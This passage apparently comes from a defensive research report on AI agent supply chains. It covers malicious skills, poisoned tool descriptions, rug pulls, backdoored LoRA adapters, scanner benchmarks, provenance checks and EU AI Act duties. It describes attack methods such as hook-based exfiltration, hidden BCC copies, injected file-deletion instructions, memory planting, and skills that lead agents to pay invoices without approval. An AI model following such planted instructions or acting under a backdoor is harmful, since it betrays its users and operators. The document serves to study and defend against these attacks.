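Some of the best-known incidents didn't involve skill marketplaces. In September 2025, the email service Postmark warned its customers about postmark-mcp, an impostor MCP server for sending email. After a series of harmless versions, the package's developer had added code that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Because the compromise was in the code, the model had no way to see the extra recipient when it asked the tool to send an email the user wanted sent. The email skill in the February survey was designed to get the same result by instructing the model, so a careful model could have refused.

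Two months earlier, an attacker had inserted text into Amazon's Q Developer extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. The text instructed the coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Here the harm would have depended on the model following the instruction, but Amazon said a coding error prevented the instruction from running.

Liu and colleagues found several skills that interfered with the software around coding agents:

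- One came with an MCP configuration file containing ready-made credentials, which connected the agent to a server in the attacker's workspace. The configuration made the connection, though the model might then choose to use the server's tools.
- One used Claude Code's hooks to watch every tool call, send the results to outside servers and copy the agent's memory at the end of each session. The code did all the harm.
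- One redirected all requests meant for Claude to the attacker's server and substituted another model. Again, the model had no say.

The substitution is a code compromise. A model chosen by the attacker then makes all the decisions, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the agent of anything. A user would still see the same interface and files, even though the agent was running on a different model.

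Some components also give their publisher ongoing control, even when there is no sign of malice. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provided a skill that ran every few hours and told the agent to check for a new version and replace its local instructions with whatever was on the website. Snyk's *Technical Report* notes that the operator could have sent malicious instructions to all 1.5 million users this way, but it doesn't report that this happened. About 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside instructions or code that a reviewer couldn't verify in advance.

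Measuring the risk from MCP servers is harder, because outsiders often can't read their tool descriptions. For *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact 179 remote servers from two public registries. Of the 76 that were reachable, 63 required a login, six failed to connect properly and seven let anyone list their tools. A scanner rated all seven as safe.

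Seven servers are far too few to be reassuring. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no poisoned descriptions would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 35%. These seven weren't a random sample, since none came from Smithery, the commercial registry that supplied most of the full sample. Smithery's hosting platform requires a login by default, which protects the servers from strangers but also keeps out researchers who want to check them for poisoned tools.

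### What the surveys could have missed

The February survey ran each skill in a container for at most 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspects and found that 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired during the runs, and that 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. Applied to all the unconfirmed suspects, these rates suggest roughly 80 missed attacks and 3,850 skills with dormant triggers. Many of those triggers may be harmless, but if even a tenth of them were malicious, the true number of malicious skills would be more than three times the reported 157.

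Attacks that unfold over several sessions are especially relevant to changes in an agent's dispositions. A skill that covertly edits an agent's memory today and exploits the edit next week would appear harmless in a one-minute test.

The small number of goal-directed skills also partly reflects the researchers' search methods, which were better suited to finding theft. In the February survey, a skill reached manual review only if it sent out the bait credentials, made undocumented network connections, ran disguised code or gained extra privileges. A skill that only changed the agent's priorities would have done none of these. Wang and colleagues' software similarly looks for sensitive operations, and they report that it tended to miss skills that did harm through their documentation or by controlling the agent. Etteib and colleagues focused on instructions, but they didn't target scripts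 outside SKILL.md.

None of the surveys covers benign skills that make an agent less safe. The researchers were looking for malicious intent, so they would rightly not have flagged the ordinary procedures that raised unsafe action rates in the experiments with benign skills. If that effect also occurs in current models, the skills that cause it could far outnumber the malicious ones.

Liu and colleagues also left out unlisted repositories, skills that companies distribute internally, official collections and MCP servers. A company's own skills may be less likely to contain malware, but they may have more access to its systems. All the surveys count listings rather than victims. Download numbers don't reliably show how many victims there were, because Snyk found that publishers can inflate them.

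The surveys don't cover adapters either, so they provide no estimate of how many public adapters contain backdoors or cause broad misalignment. The methods used to survey skills would be hard to apply to adapters, because they rely on reading instructions and watching for network connections. A comparable survey would have to test each adapter's base model with and without the adapter on a wide range of tasks, and it could still miss backdoors with unknown triggers.

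## Tests of tools that screen components before use

Survey teams confirmed malicious skills by reading them. Buyers are more likely to run a scanner before installing anything, because few have the time or training to do the same. The best scanner catches nearly all the malicious skills in the largest test so far, but it also flags many harmless ones. If malicious skills are as rare as one large survey found, over 99% of its alarms would be false. Tests for adapters are much less mature. None of these tools measures whether a component changes an agent's disposition.

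### Scanners for skills

Guo and colleagues compared 12 scanner setups on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The 703 real malicious skills they collected were too alike to make a fair test, so they used a language model with its refusals removed to write another 3,214, covering 108 combinations of attack method, purpose and hiding place. They ran each generated skill in an isolated container and kept it only if they saw evidence of the intended attack. The remaining 27 malicious skills came from the scanners' own test suites.

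| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Hostile code caught | Hostile instructions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 96.5% | 83.1% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 99.2% | 74.8% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 46.9% | 18.7% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | Not given | Not given |
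| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | Not given | Not given |

The first three tools use a language model to read a skill's instructions and scripts together. The others look for known patterns or known malware, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss most attacks.

In the paper's full results, the best scanner, Sentry's, caught 98.4% of all the malicious skills and did almost as well on hostile instructions as on hostile code. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the scanner catches 98.4% of hostile code but collapses on hostile instructions. The other scanners did do worse on instructions than on code. The gap was widest for skills that slant an agent's output, of which AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% and Cisco's better setup 32.1%. These skills are hard to judge because a harmless skill may also give the agent a role and rules for its answers, so the scanner has to determine whether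 the rules serve the advertised task.

Sentry's 97.6% may still be too high. Guo and colleagues kept generated text attacks that the agent followed, but also those it noticed and refused. The refused attacks are probably easier for a scanner's model to detect too.

The ranking also depends on the mix of attacks. VirusTotal came near the bottom overall but would look like one of the best scanners if judged only on the 703 real skills. It caught 87.9% of them because most delivered malware. It caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials.

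General prompt-injection filters are no substitute. One, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the benchmark, including all 4,000 benign ones. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only six benign skills but missed 87% of the malicious ones. Combining such a filter with a scanner for ordinary software packages didn't help much. Flagging a skill when either tool raised an alarm produced too many false alarms, and flagging it only when both did usually missed most attacks.

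### How many alarms would be real

Recall doesn't tell a buyer how seriously to take an alarm, because that also depends on how common malicious skills are. Suppose a share p of all skills is malicious, and a scanner flags a share r of the malicious skills and a share f of the benign ones. The share of alarms that are real is then

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

In their February survey, Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious. At that rate, 100,000 skills would include 160 malicious ones. Sentry's scanner would catch about 157 of them, but it would also flag about 23,400 benign skills. Only about one in 150 flagged skills would be malicious.

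The scan would still be useful to a buyer willing to reject everything it flags, since only about 3 of the 76,000 skills that passed would be malicious. But that means giving up nearly a quarter of all skills, and many buyers would presumably start to override the alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.16%.

The figures in this example come from different sources. The benign skills in the benchmark were the most downloaded on ClawHub, which Guo and colleagues chose as a demanding test because attackers often impersonate popular skills. A random sample might set off fewer alarms. The 0.16% rate of malicious skills comes from two other registries and excludes those the survey missed. If 11.9% of skills were malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub during a large malware campaign, 36% of alarms would be real.

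VirusTotal's tiny false-alarm rate needs a caveat as well, because ClawHub's own VirusTotal screening had probably helped to select the benign skills.

### Scanners that raise fewer alarms

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that runs on a small local model. Fixed rules first collect suspicious operations from all the skill's files. The model then works out the skill's purpose and which capabilities it requires, and judges the operations against those capabilities. For example, a skill for deploying software may need network access, but a skill for formatting documents probably doesn't.

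This scanner caught 86.9% of the malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' benchmark and flagged 5.1% of the benign ones. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, about 2.7% of its alarms would be real, four times Sentry's figure but still very low. Many of the malicious skills it missed replace the agent's identity or redirect its task, the two categories closest to changing an agent's goals.

Results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Ou and colleagues also tested a scanner called SkillWard, which caught 60.7% of the malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' benchmark but only 7.1% of the 157 real ones from the February survey.

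Etteib and colleagues accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms. In their method, a very small model reads the whole skill, and software measures how much attention each passage draws, meaning how heavily the model relies on it when processing later text. The method assumes that an instruction has to draw attention to be followed. A stronger model then judges only the five passages that draw the most attention. The researchers set the alarm threshold high enough that no benign skill in their calibration set triggered it.

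In a laboratory test, this method caught 11 of 21 malicious skills with no false alarms. When reviewers agreed that a flagged marketplace skill was either malicious or a false alarm, it was malicious 83% of the time. Counting every disputed case and every offensive security tool as a false alarm would lower the figure to 36%, still far above the 0.7% in the Sentry example. The method suits a marketplace looking for skills to remove, but a buyer can't rely much on a pass if the scanner misses about half of all attacks.

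The judge also seems to have done better with less text. It caught 68 of the 82 confirmed skills with a hidden purpose when it was given five passages, and 37 when it was given everything. Reviewers checked only skills that at least one of the two approaches had flagged, so the number that both missed is unknown.

### A scanner for tool descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner for tool descriptions, which are much shorter than skills. It flags a description that contains typical instruction phrases or encoded text, or is longer than 500 characters. The scanner rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 benign descriptions (7.2%).

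The check for instruction phrases accounted for all 20 detections. The check for encoded text found nothing because it didn't cover the encoding the attackers used. Some of the 25 scenarios that got through put the hostile text outside the description, where the scanner didn't check. Others phrased the instruction as a policy, wrote it in another language or used invisible characters. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that sensibly told the model to use a related tool instead.

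Such a scanner would presumably also let through the praise that made models favor one tool over another in Wang's experiments, because that praise contained no instructions.

### Probing an adapter for a backdoor

An adapter has no text to scan, so a tester has to run it or analyze its weights. Lelle tried both on the backdoored classifiers described earlier, which had learned from a few poisoned examples to label an attack "benign" when a trigger phrase came before it.

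The first method, behavioral probing, puts candidate phrases in front of attacks that the classifier should catch. For each phrase, the tester records the share of attacks that get through, then calculates two scores:

- the average share across all the phrases
- the gap between the highest share and that average

In one adapter with 20 poisoned examples, the best phrase let through 53% of attacks, compared with an average of 9%. This 44-point gap suggests that the adapter responds to something specific. For a clean adapter, both the best phrase's rate and the gap are close to zero.

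Lelle measured how well each score separates poisoned adapters from clean ones by its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lelle had 30 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones, or 120 pairs, so an AUC of 0.925 means the poisoned adapter scored higher in the equivalent of 111 pairs.

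Both scores had an AUC of 1.000 when the 20 or so phrases included some that resembled the trigger, even if the trigger itself was not among them. When Lelle removed all such phrases, the AUC fell to 0.925 for the average and 0.908 for the gap. At a threshold that flagged none of the clean adapters, the two scores still caught 87% and 83% of the poisoned ones. The missed adapters all had fewer than 20 poisoned examples, and their triggers did not work reliably.

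A second trigger, made of common words, was harder to find. When the probes included no phrases similar to the trigger, the gap didn't distinguish poisoned adapters from clean ones. It was 0.029 for a clean adapter and between 0.019 and 0.031 for three poisoned ones. The average caught two of the three. Since a real tester doesn't know the trigger, this result is probably a better guide than the perfect scores.

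Four clean adapters are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if they were a random sample, no false alarms among them would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 53%.

Probing would be harder still for an agent. Lelle's classifier has only two answers, so the tester knows what wrong behavior to look for. An adapter might make an agent delete files, leak data or recommend a brand, and a tester would have to check for each of these while guessing the trigger.

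### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

The second method doesn't run the adapter at all. For each matrix the adapter changes, Lelle calculated the size of the change, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions:

s = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

BA is the product of the adapter's two thin matrices, and ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of BA's squared entries. The score is the standard deviation of s across all 196 matrices and measures how unevenly the adapter spreads its changes. It takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor.

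On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, for an AUC of 1.000. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC fell to 0.645, and none of the other 18 weight statistics that Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. Even clean adapters differ slightly when trained from different random starting points. Poisoning shifted the score by about four times that variation in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of it in the larger one.

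The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold that worked perfectly at rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and all of them, clean and poisoned, at rank 32. To set the threshold, a buyer would therefore need several clean adapters of the same rank for the same base model, and few buyers will have them. Probing transferred better between models. The threshold for the gap, set on the smaller model, correctly sorted all seven adapters Lelle probed on the larger one, though the probes included phrases similar to the trigger.

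### Suppressing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't tell whether an adapter has a backdoor might try to weaken any that exists. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoRA-Patch* for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusing. On Llama 3.1 8B, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did.

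While the model is answering, LoRA-Patch adds a fixed vector, mostly along the base model's refusal direction, to the activations in the last eight layers. It does not change the weights. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after the patch, averaged over five kinds of backdoor, for adapters trained on two tasks.

| Model | Math adapters, before → after | Commonsense adapters, before → after |
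|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% → 39.0% | 73.5% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% → 40.2% | 75.4% → 60.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% → 50.1% | 78.6% → 71.1% |

The patch lowered the math adapters' accuracy by only about two points. Further training on clean data barely reduced the attacks. But triggers still worked 39% to 71% of the time after the patch, so the adapters remained unsafe to use. An attacker who knows about the patch can also train the adapter to keep its refusal direction close to the base model's. When Huo and colleagues tried this, the patch's average relative reduction in attack success fell from 56% to 22%.

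The patch is also designed only to restore lost refusals. An adapter that makes a model recommend a particular brand of medicine may leave its refusals of harmful requests intact, so there is no reason to expect the patch to correct the recommendations.

### Testing for a changed disposition

Even a perfect scanner would pass the harmless skills that raised agents' unsafe action rates. To find that kind of effect, a tester has to compare the same agent with and without the component. The experiments on skills, memory and adapters suggest five conditions:

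| Condition | Component | Memory and other saved files |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Absent | Clean copy |
| Installed | Loaded | Clean copy |
| Stand-in | Replaced by neutral text of the same length | Clean copy |
| Removed | Uninstalled after several sessions of normal use | As the agent left them |
| Restored | Absent | Clean copy from a backup |

The component's total effect is the difference between the agent with the component installed and the baseline. The stand-in shows how much of that effect comes from simply adding text. For an adapter, a better stand-in is another adapter trained for the same job on data the tester trusts.

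**Unrelated tasks.** The tests should include tasks that the component doesn't mention and that leave the agent a real choice. For the office assistant's calendar plugin, these could include handling an invoice that lacks the usual approval, choosing between two suppliers or responding to a request for a colleague's home address. The tester should decide in advance what counts as a worse choice. The tester should also record refusals, failed attempts and completed actions separately, because an increase in completed actions could mean that the agent has become more able rather than more willing.

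The format of the test tasks matters as well as their subject. Some adapters trained on insecure code misbehaved only in certain formats, or in ways that the standard questions didn't cover. An audit for hidden behavior therefore needs to test for several kinds of misconduct in several formats, including some that resemble the component's own material. It could still miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the tests, which is one reason to keep a guard that checks each action during normal use.

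**Repeated runs.** Identical runs can give different results, so a tester should compare rates over many of them.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. A tester would need about 370 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level, of detecting a rise from 43.1% to 53.4%, the increase that harmless skills caused. Using the same requests in both conditions could reduce that number. For rare behavior, 300 runs without a violation would still be consistent with a true rate of about 1%.

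If a component plants a note in the agent's memory, the note may have no effect until the next session. The tester should therefore let the agent do ordinary work with the component for several sessions, then give the agent unrelated tasks in new sessions.

**Removal.** The tester then uninstalls the component but keeps the files the agent has written. If the behavior continues, the tester restores those files from the backup. If the behavior then stops, something the agent saved was keeping it going, and comparing the two sets of files should narrow down which lines are responsible. If it still continues, the tester should check whether the component changed something else, such as a startup command or the model's weights.

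## What signatures, version pins and bills of materials establish

A test of an agent with and without a component applies only to the versions tested. If a calendar server's tool description changes the next day, the operator is running an agent that nobody has tested. Provenance records can reveal the change because they show who made each component, what it was made from, and whether it has changed since, but they can't show how the agent will behave.

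### Hashes, signatures, pins and lists

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. The usual function, SHA-256, gives "hello" a digest that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. An operator who stores a file's digest can therefore recompute it later to check whether even one character has changed, although a match doesn't mean that the file was safe to begin with.

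A digital signature links a file's digest to a key. The publisher computes the digest and combines it with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, and the check fails if the file has changed or a different key made the signature.

The operator also has to know who owns the signing key. The signed tool definitions of Assay, an open-source project, include a public key next to the signature, but an impostor could include their own key in the same way. Sigstore, a common signing system, addresses this by linking signatures to accounts. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that the publisher signs with a short-lived key tied to a login identity, and a public log lets others verify the signature. This establishes which account signed the file, but not whether the account's owner is honest or still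 controls it.

A version pin makes the installer use one approved version instead of the newest. Pinning would have protected early users of postmark-mcp, the impostor email server, because its developer added the hostile code only after a series of harmless versions. The hostile version could still have had a valid signature. Pins also hold back security fixes, so operators have to keep reviewing updates. A pinned version number is weaker than a pinned digest because the host could serve a different file under the same number.

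A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of everything in a system, with versions and origins. A related framework, SLSA, covers how a publisher built a package, including who ran the build, with what instructions and from which dependencies. Both help an operator find affected systems when a component turns out to be bad, but only if that component was listed.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

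The operator has no file to pin for a remote tool, because the server supplies the tool's descriptions and can change them. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a provider gains approval for a harmless tool and then changes it. The threat catalog *MCP-38* (March 2026) reports that MCP clients (the software that connects an agent to its tools) didn't alert users when a tool's definition changed.

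The simplest defense is to compare each new description with a stored copy:

1. When the operator approves a tool, the client puts its name, description and input schema into a standard form, so that harmless differences such as the order of fields don't matter.
2. The client hashes the result and stores the digest.
3. Each time it fetches the tool list, it repeats the calculation before the model sees any of the text.
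4. If a digest differs, it withholds the tool and shows the operator what changed.

Vercel's *ai@7.0.19*, a release of a toolkit for building agents, added functions that fingerprint tool definitions and detect changes. Each application still has to store the approved fingerprints and handle any mismatch. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes keeping the fingerprints in a file alongside the project's code, so that developers review a changed tool description as they would a code change. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies an alert for when a tool's schema no longer matches its stored baseline.

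*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers sign each tool's definition, which contains its description, schema, version and required permissions. The client checks the signature, then compares the definition with the one the user last approved. The user must approve the tool again if it has a new version number, or if its definition has changed without one.

Bhatt and colleagues present this as a defense against tool poisoning, but they use the term for impersonation, in which a hostile tool poses as a trusted one. A signature helps against impersonation, but it doesn't stop a provider from putting hostile instructions in a description and signing it under their own name.

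The design also depends on users reading what they approve. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that some clients' approval windows made users scroll sideways to see the full values, and that five of the seven clients tested didn't check tool descriptions for suspicious content.

Changes may be rare enough for operators to review, though frequent alerts would make careless approval more likely. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. About 3.3% of the registry descriptions, which are limited to 100 characters, changed within 30 days. At that rate, an operator with 20 servers would see fewer than one change a month. The descriptions that models read are separate and may change more often.

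Bharti also tested whether reviewers could save effort by rechecking just the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed. Comparing digests works better because it doesn't require predicting which servers will change.

MCP doesn't yet require any of this. A proposal for servers to publish a digest of every tool was still open on May 1, 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that had implemented the idea early. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists neither digests nor signatures for tool definitions among the changes in the July revision. The revision does let clients subscribe to notices that a tool list has changed, but a dishonest server could choose not to send them. A separate draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, has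 sections on signing tool definitions and detecting rug pulls.

### The same description with different behavior

A provider can also change what a tool does without editing its description. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number but starts uploading the user's financial documents. If the tool's definition stays the same, its digest will still match, although limits on the tool's permissions might stop the upload.

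*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks what a tool returns. It records the tool's responses to a set of test inputs at approval, then later resends a secret selection of those inputs and compares the answers. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 tools from 16 published servers gave responses that differed from the recorded ones, although the servers' version pins hadn't changed. Such a change isn't necessarily an attack, since a tool may draw on a data source that has changed, but it shows that pinning a version doesn't guarantee fixed behavior.

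In an experiment where an agent's tools were swapped for altered ones, the check reduced the number of tasks contaminated by bad tool output from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent's task success didn't change, so an operator who measured only success would have missed the contamination. Two altered tools always passed because their output matched the originals' on every stored input. A tool that gives its usual answer while copying the user's data elsewhere would also pass.

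### What the registries check

The official MCP registry mainly verifies names. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that publishers must prove control of a GitHub account or web domain before they can list servers under its name. The registry, which its documentation describes as a preview, leaves security scanning to package hosts and marketplaces. Its records give a server's name, location and launch instructions. A remote server's location is a web address, and the record does not fix the tool descriptions that the address will return.

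For most package types, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires the package to contain the server's registered name, which shows that whoever controls the package agreed to the listing. Listings for MCPB packages must instead give a web address containing "mcp" and a SHA-256 digest of the file. The registry doesn't verify the digest, but clients do before installation. In the documented examples, listings for npm and PyPI, the main JavaScript and Python package hosts, identify a package by name and version. Container listings may use either a movable tag or a digest.

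Even a name check can fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45781*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in versions of the registry before 1.7.9. If a container host was too busy to respond, the registry skipped the ownership check and accepted the listing, so a publisher could list someone else's container under their own name.

Skill registries concentrate on scanning. ClawHub's *Vercel Ai Sdk*, a typical listing, shows separate results for static analysis, VirusTotal and an assessment of risks to agents. It already rated the skill as reasonable to install while the VirusTotal result was still pending. Installing a skill also doesn't always pin its version. The command in Vercel's *Migrate AI SDK 6.x to 7.0* names a repository and a skill but no version or digest, so people who run it on different days may get different text.

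No one seems to have published how many public skills, adapters or models are signed. In ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found that 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits (saved changes to code) were signed. Developers who sign their commits tend to be more security-conscious than average, so the rate for skills could well be lower.

### Skills that fetch more text

A digest of a skill should cover its whole folder, because a change to a script can matter as much as a change to SKILL.md. But it can't cover text that the skill downloads while running, so the publisher of the financial-advice skill on ClawHub, for example, could have changed the list of products without changing the digest.

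The record for a skill that fetches outside content needs to include the address of everything it fetches and a digest of the approved content. The agent's software can then check each download against the digest before the model reads it. This works for a style guide that rarely changes, but not for live prices. For those, the operator can only restrict which addresses the skill may use and what the agent may do with the results. A skill that overwrites its own instructions, as Moltbook's was designed to do, is easier to catch because its local files no longer match the approved version.

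### Models and adapters

Publishers who sign a model often sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that this leaves out templates and settings, which people frequently edit afterwards. The altered chat templates described earlier would therefore pass a check of the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs would prevent this tampering.

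Most people who run models on their own machines use compressed copies, usually made by someone other than the developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that the developer's signature doesn't cover these copies. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that doesn't prove they compressed the original faithfully. To verify that, an outsider would have to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

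Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular compressed format. Although 148 made the source material available, none recorded everything needed for an exact rebuild. Most of the missing information was about the software environment. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information alone. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Better records would therefore make it possible to check many of these compressed copies.

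An adapter's record should include:

- the digest of its base model, because the same adapter can behave differently on another one
- its rank, scale factor and the matrices it changes
- the datasets and any other model that generated or scored the training data
- every merge, with the digests of all the inputs and the software settings

Misaligned behavior can pass from a teacher model to a student through generated data, even when the data has been filtered. A record of which model generated an adapter's training data would therefore give an operator a reason to test the adapter. An operator who has the inputs and settings of a merge can redo it and compare digests.

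The two main bill-of-materials formats can record much of this. CycloneDX has supported machine-learning models since version 1.5, released in 2023, with fields for a model's architecture, datasets, intended uses and the components it derives from. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has an AI profile that covers training, limitations and safety risk, a separate profile for datasets, and a way to link a model to its training data. Publishers fill in these fields themselves, and software can check that an entry has the right format but not that it's true.

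### Memory

A fixed digest is of little use for an agent's memory because the agent is supposed to change that memory. Each entry needs its own record, which should name the source (the user, a particular email, a web page or the agent's own inference), the time, the session and the components loaded at that moment. The record should also include a digest of the source text, so that someone can later check what the agent read.

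The agent's software, rather than the model, should record the source of each note in memory, because a model that has accepted a planted claim may also describe it as the user's wish. When an agent condenses several notes into one, the new note should keep all of their sources. Otherwise, the record that a claim came from a stranger's email could be lost the first time that claim is combined with others.

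An accurate record of a memory's source can still mislead. If a "Summarize with AI" button planted a memory, the log would attribute it to the user unless it also recorded that the message that created it came from a link.

### A record for one office assistant

Suppose a firm's assistant has one base model, one adapter, two MCP servers and three skills. Its record might look like this:

| Component | Approved version | Content with a stored digest | Signer | Other entries |
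|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 | Weights, chat template and settings | Developer | Compression settings |
| Expense adapter | 1.2 | Adapter file and settings | Adapter's publisher | Base-model digest, training data, no merges |
| Calendar server, remote | 2.0 | Four tool definitions | Calendar company | Web address |
| Document server, local | 1.4 | Package and five tool definitions | Software company | Source of the package |
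| PDF skill | 3.1 | Whole folder | Skill's author | Fetches nothing |
| Meetings skill | 1.0 | Whole folder | Skill's author | Fetches nothing |
| Travel skill | 2.2 | Whole folder and one web page | The firm | Address of the page |

If each package, folder, tool definition and web page gets its own digest, and the model and adapter get one each, the record contains 16. The firm can also hash the list of digests to get a single number for the whole assembly:

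D = H(d₁, d₂, …, d₁₆)

Any change to the hashed content changes D. If the firm stores D with its behavioral test results, it can see from a new value that those results may no longer apply. The results can also stop applying while D stays the same, because the calendar company can change the code on its own server. D doesn't cover memory, which has its own log.

Suppose the calendar company adds a sentence to one tool description, telling the agent to copy an outside address into every invitation. The company signs the new definition and leaves the version number at 2.0. When the client next fetches the tool list, the signature is valid and the version number matches the record. But one of the four definitions has a different digest, so the client withholds that tool and shows the firm the added sentence.

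The client has to run this comparison on the list it is about to give the model, because a separate monitoring service might receive the old description while the agent receives the new one.

Now suppose the calendar is unchanged but the meetings skill was harmful from the start. Its author sincerely believes that assistants ask too many questions. After loading the skill, the agent begins paying invoices without approval, as in the earlier example of a changed disposition. The author signed the skill under their real name, the firm approved version 1.0, and nobody has altered it since.

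The table compares these cases with two others. In one, an intruder who lacks the company's key changes the calendar's description. In the other, the company changes the calendar's code but not its description.

| Check | Company changes description | Intruder changes description | Company changes code only | Harmful skill, honestly signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
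| Version number | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stored digest | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| List of component names and versions | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Comparison of tool responses | Probably passes | Probably passes | May fail | Doesn't apply |

The meetings skill passes every check that applies to it because the firm approved the harmful text. Only someone who read the skill critically, or tested the agent on unrelated work with and without the skill, could notice the problem.

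Once somebody notices the problem, the firm can search the record for the skill's digest to find every other agent that loaded it, including copies under a different name. It can also check the memory log for what those agents saved while the skill was active.

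## What laws, standards and vendors require

As of December 2026, no general rule in EU or US law requires a business to list every component its agent loads. Most existing rules were written for ordinary software or whole models. They sometimes cover adapters but rarely cover text-only skills or the descriptions of remote tools. Some voluntary guidance covers all three.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers need information from their suppliers, so Article 25 requires a written agreement between them. This requirement covers anyone who supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk system, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* explains that suppliers may have trained, retrained or tested parts of the system,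 so they should give the provider the necessary information and technical access.

That wording isn't limited to code, so it could cover a skill, a remote tool or an adapter. One published copy of *Article 25* also lists AI models, but "components" probably covers an adapter either way. The bigger limit is an exception for open-source suppliers, which the European Commission's *Article 25* mentions in its summary. Someone who publishes a skill under an open-source license doesn't have to sign anything, and many of the components in public registries presumably qualify.

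Under Article 25, a business also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The Act counts a modification as substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

An employer could meet that definition with a page of text. Suppose it gives a hiring assistant a skill about filling vacancies quickly, and the assistant starts rejecting applicants who mention a disability. The employer may have become the provider, with all the duties that brings, even though the skill contains no code and never mentions disability. This provision is probably the closest binding law comes to a rule about changed dispositions. But it works only if somebody notices the change, and a business has little reason to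 look for evidence that would increase its own duties.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk obligations and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

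Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that the amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Providers of these models must document them for businesses that build on them and publish a summary of the training data, with lighter duties for open models. These rules give an operator some information about the base model but rarely about an adapter. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

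Almost no adapter will come close to the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations and a threshold of 2.4 × 10²³. Training it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. Yet 6,000 bad examples were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The threshold may be a sensible way to spare small developers paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behavior.

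### The Cyber Resilience Act

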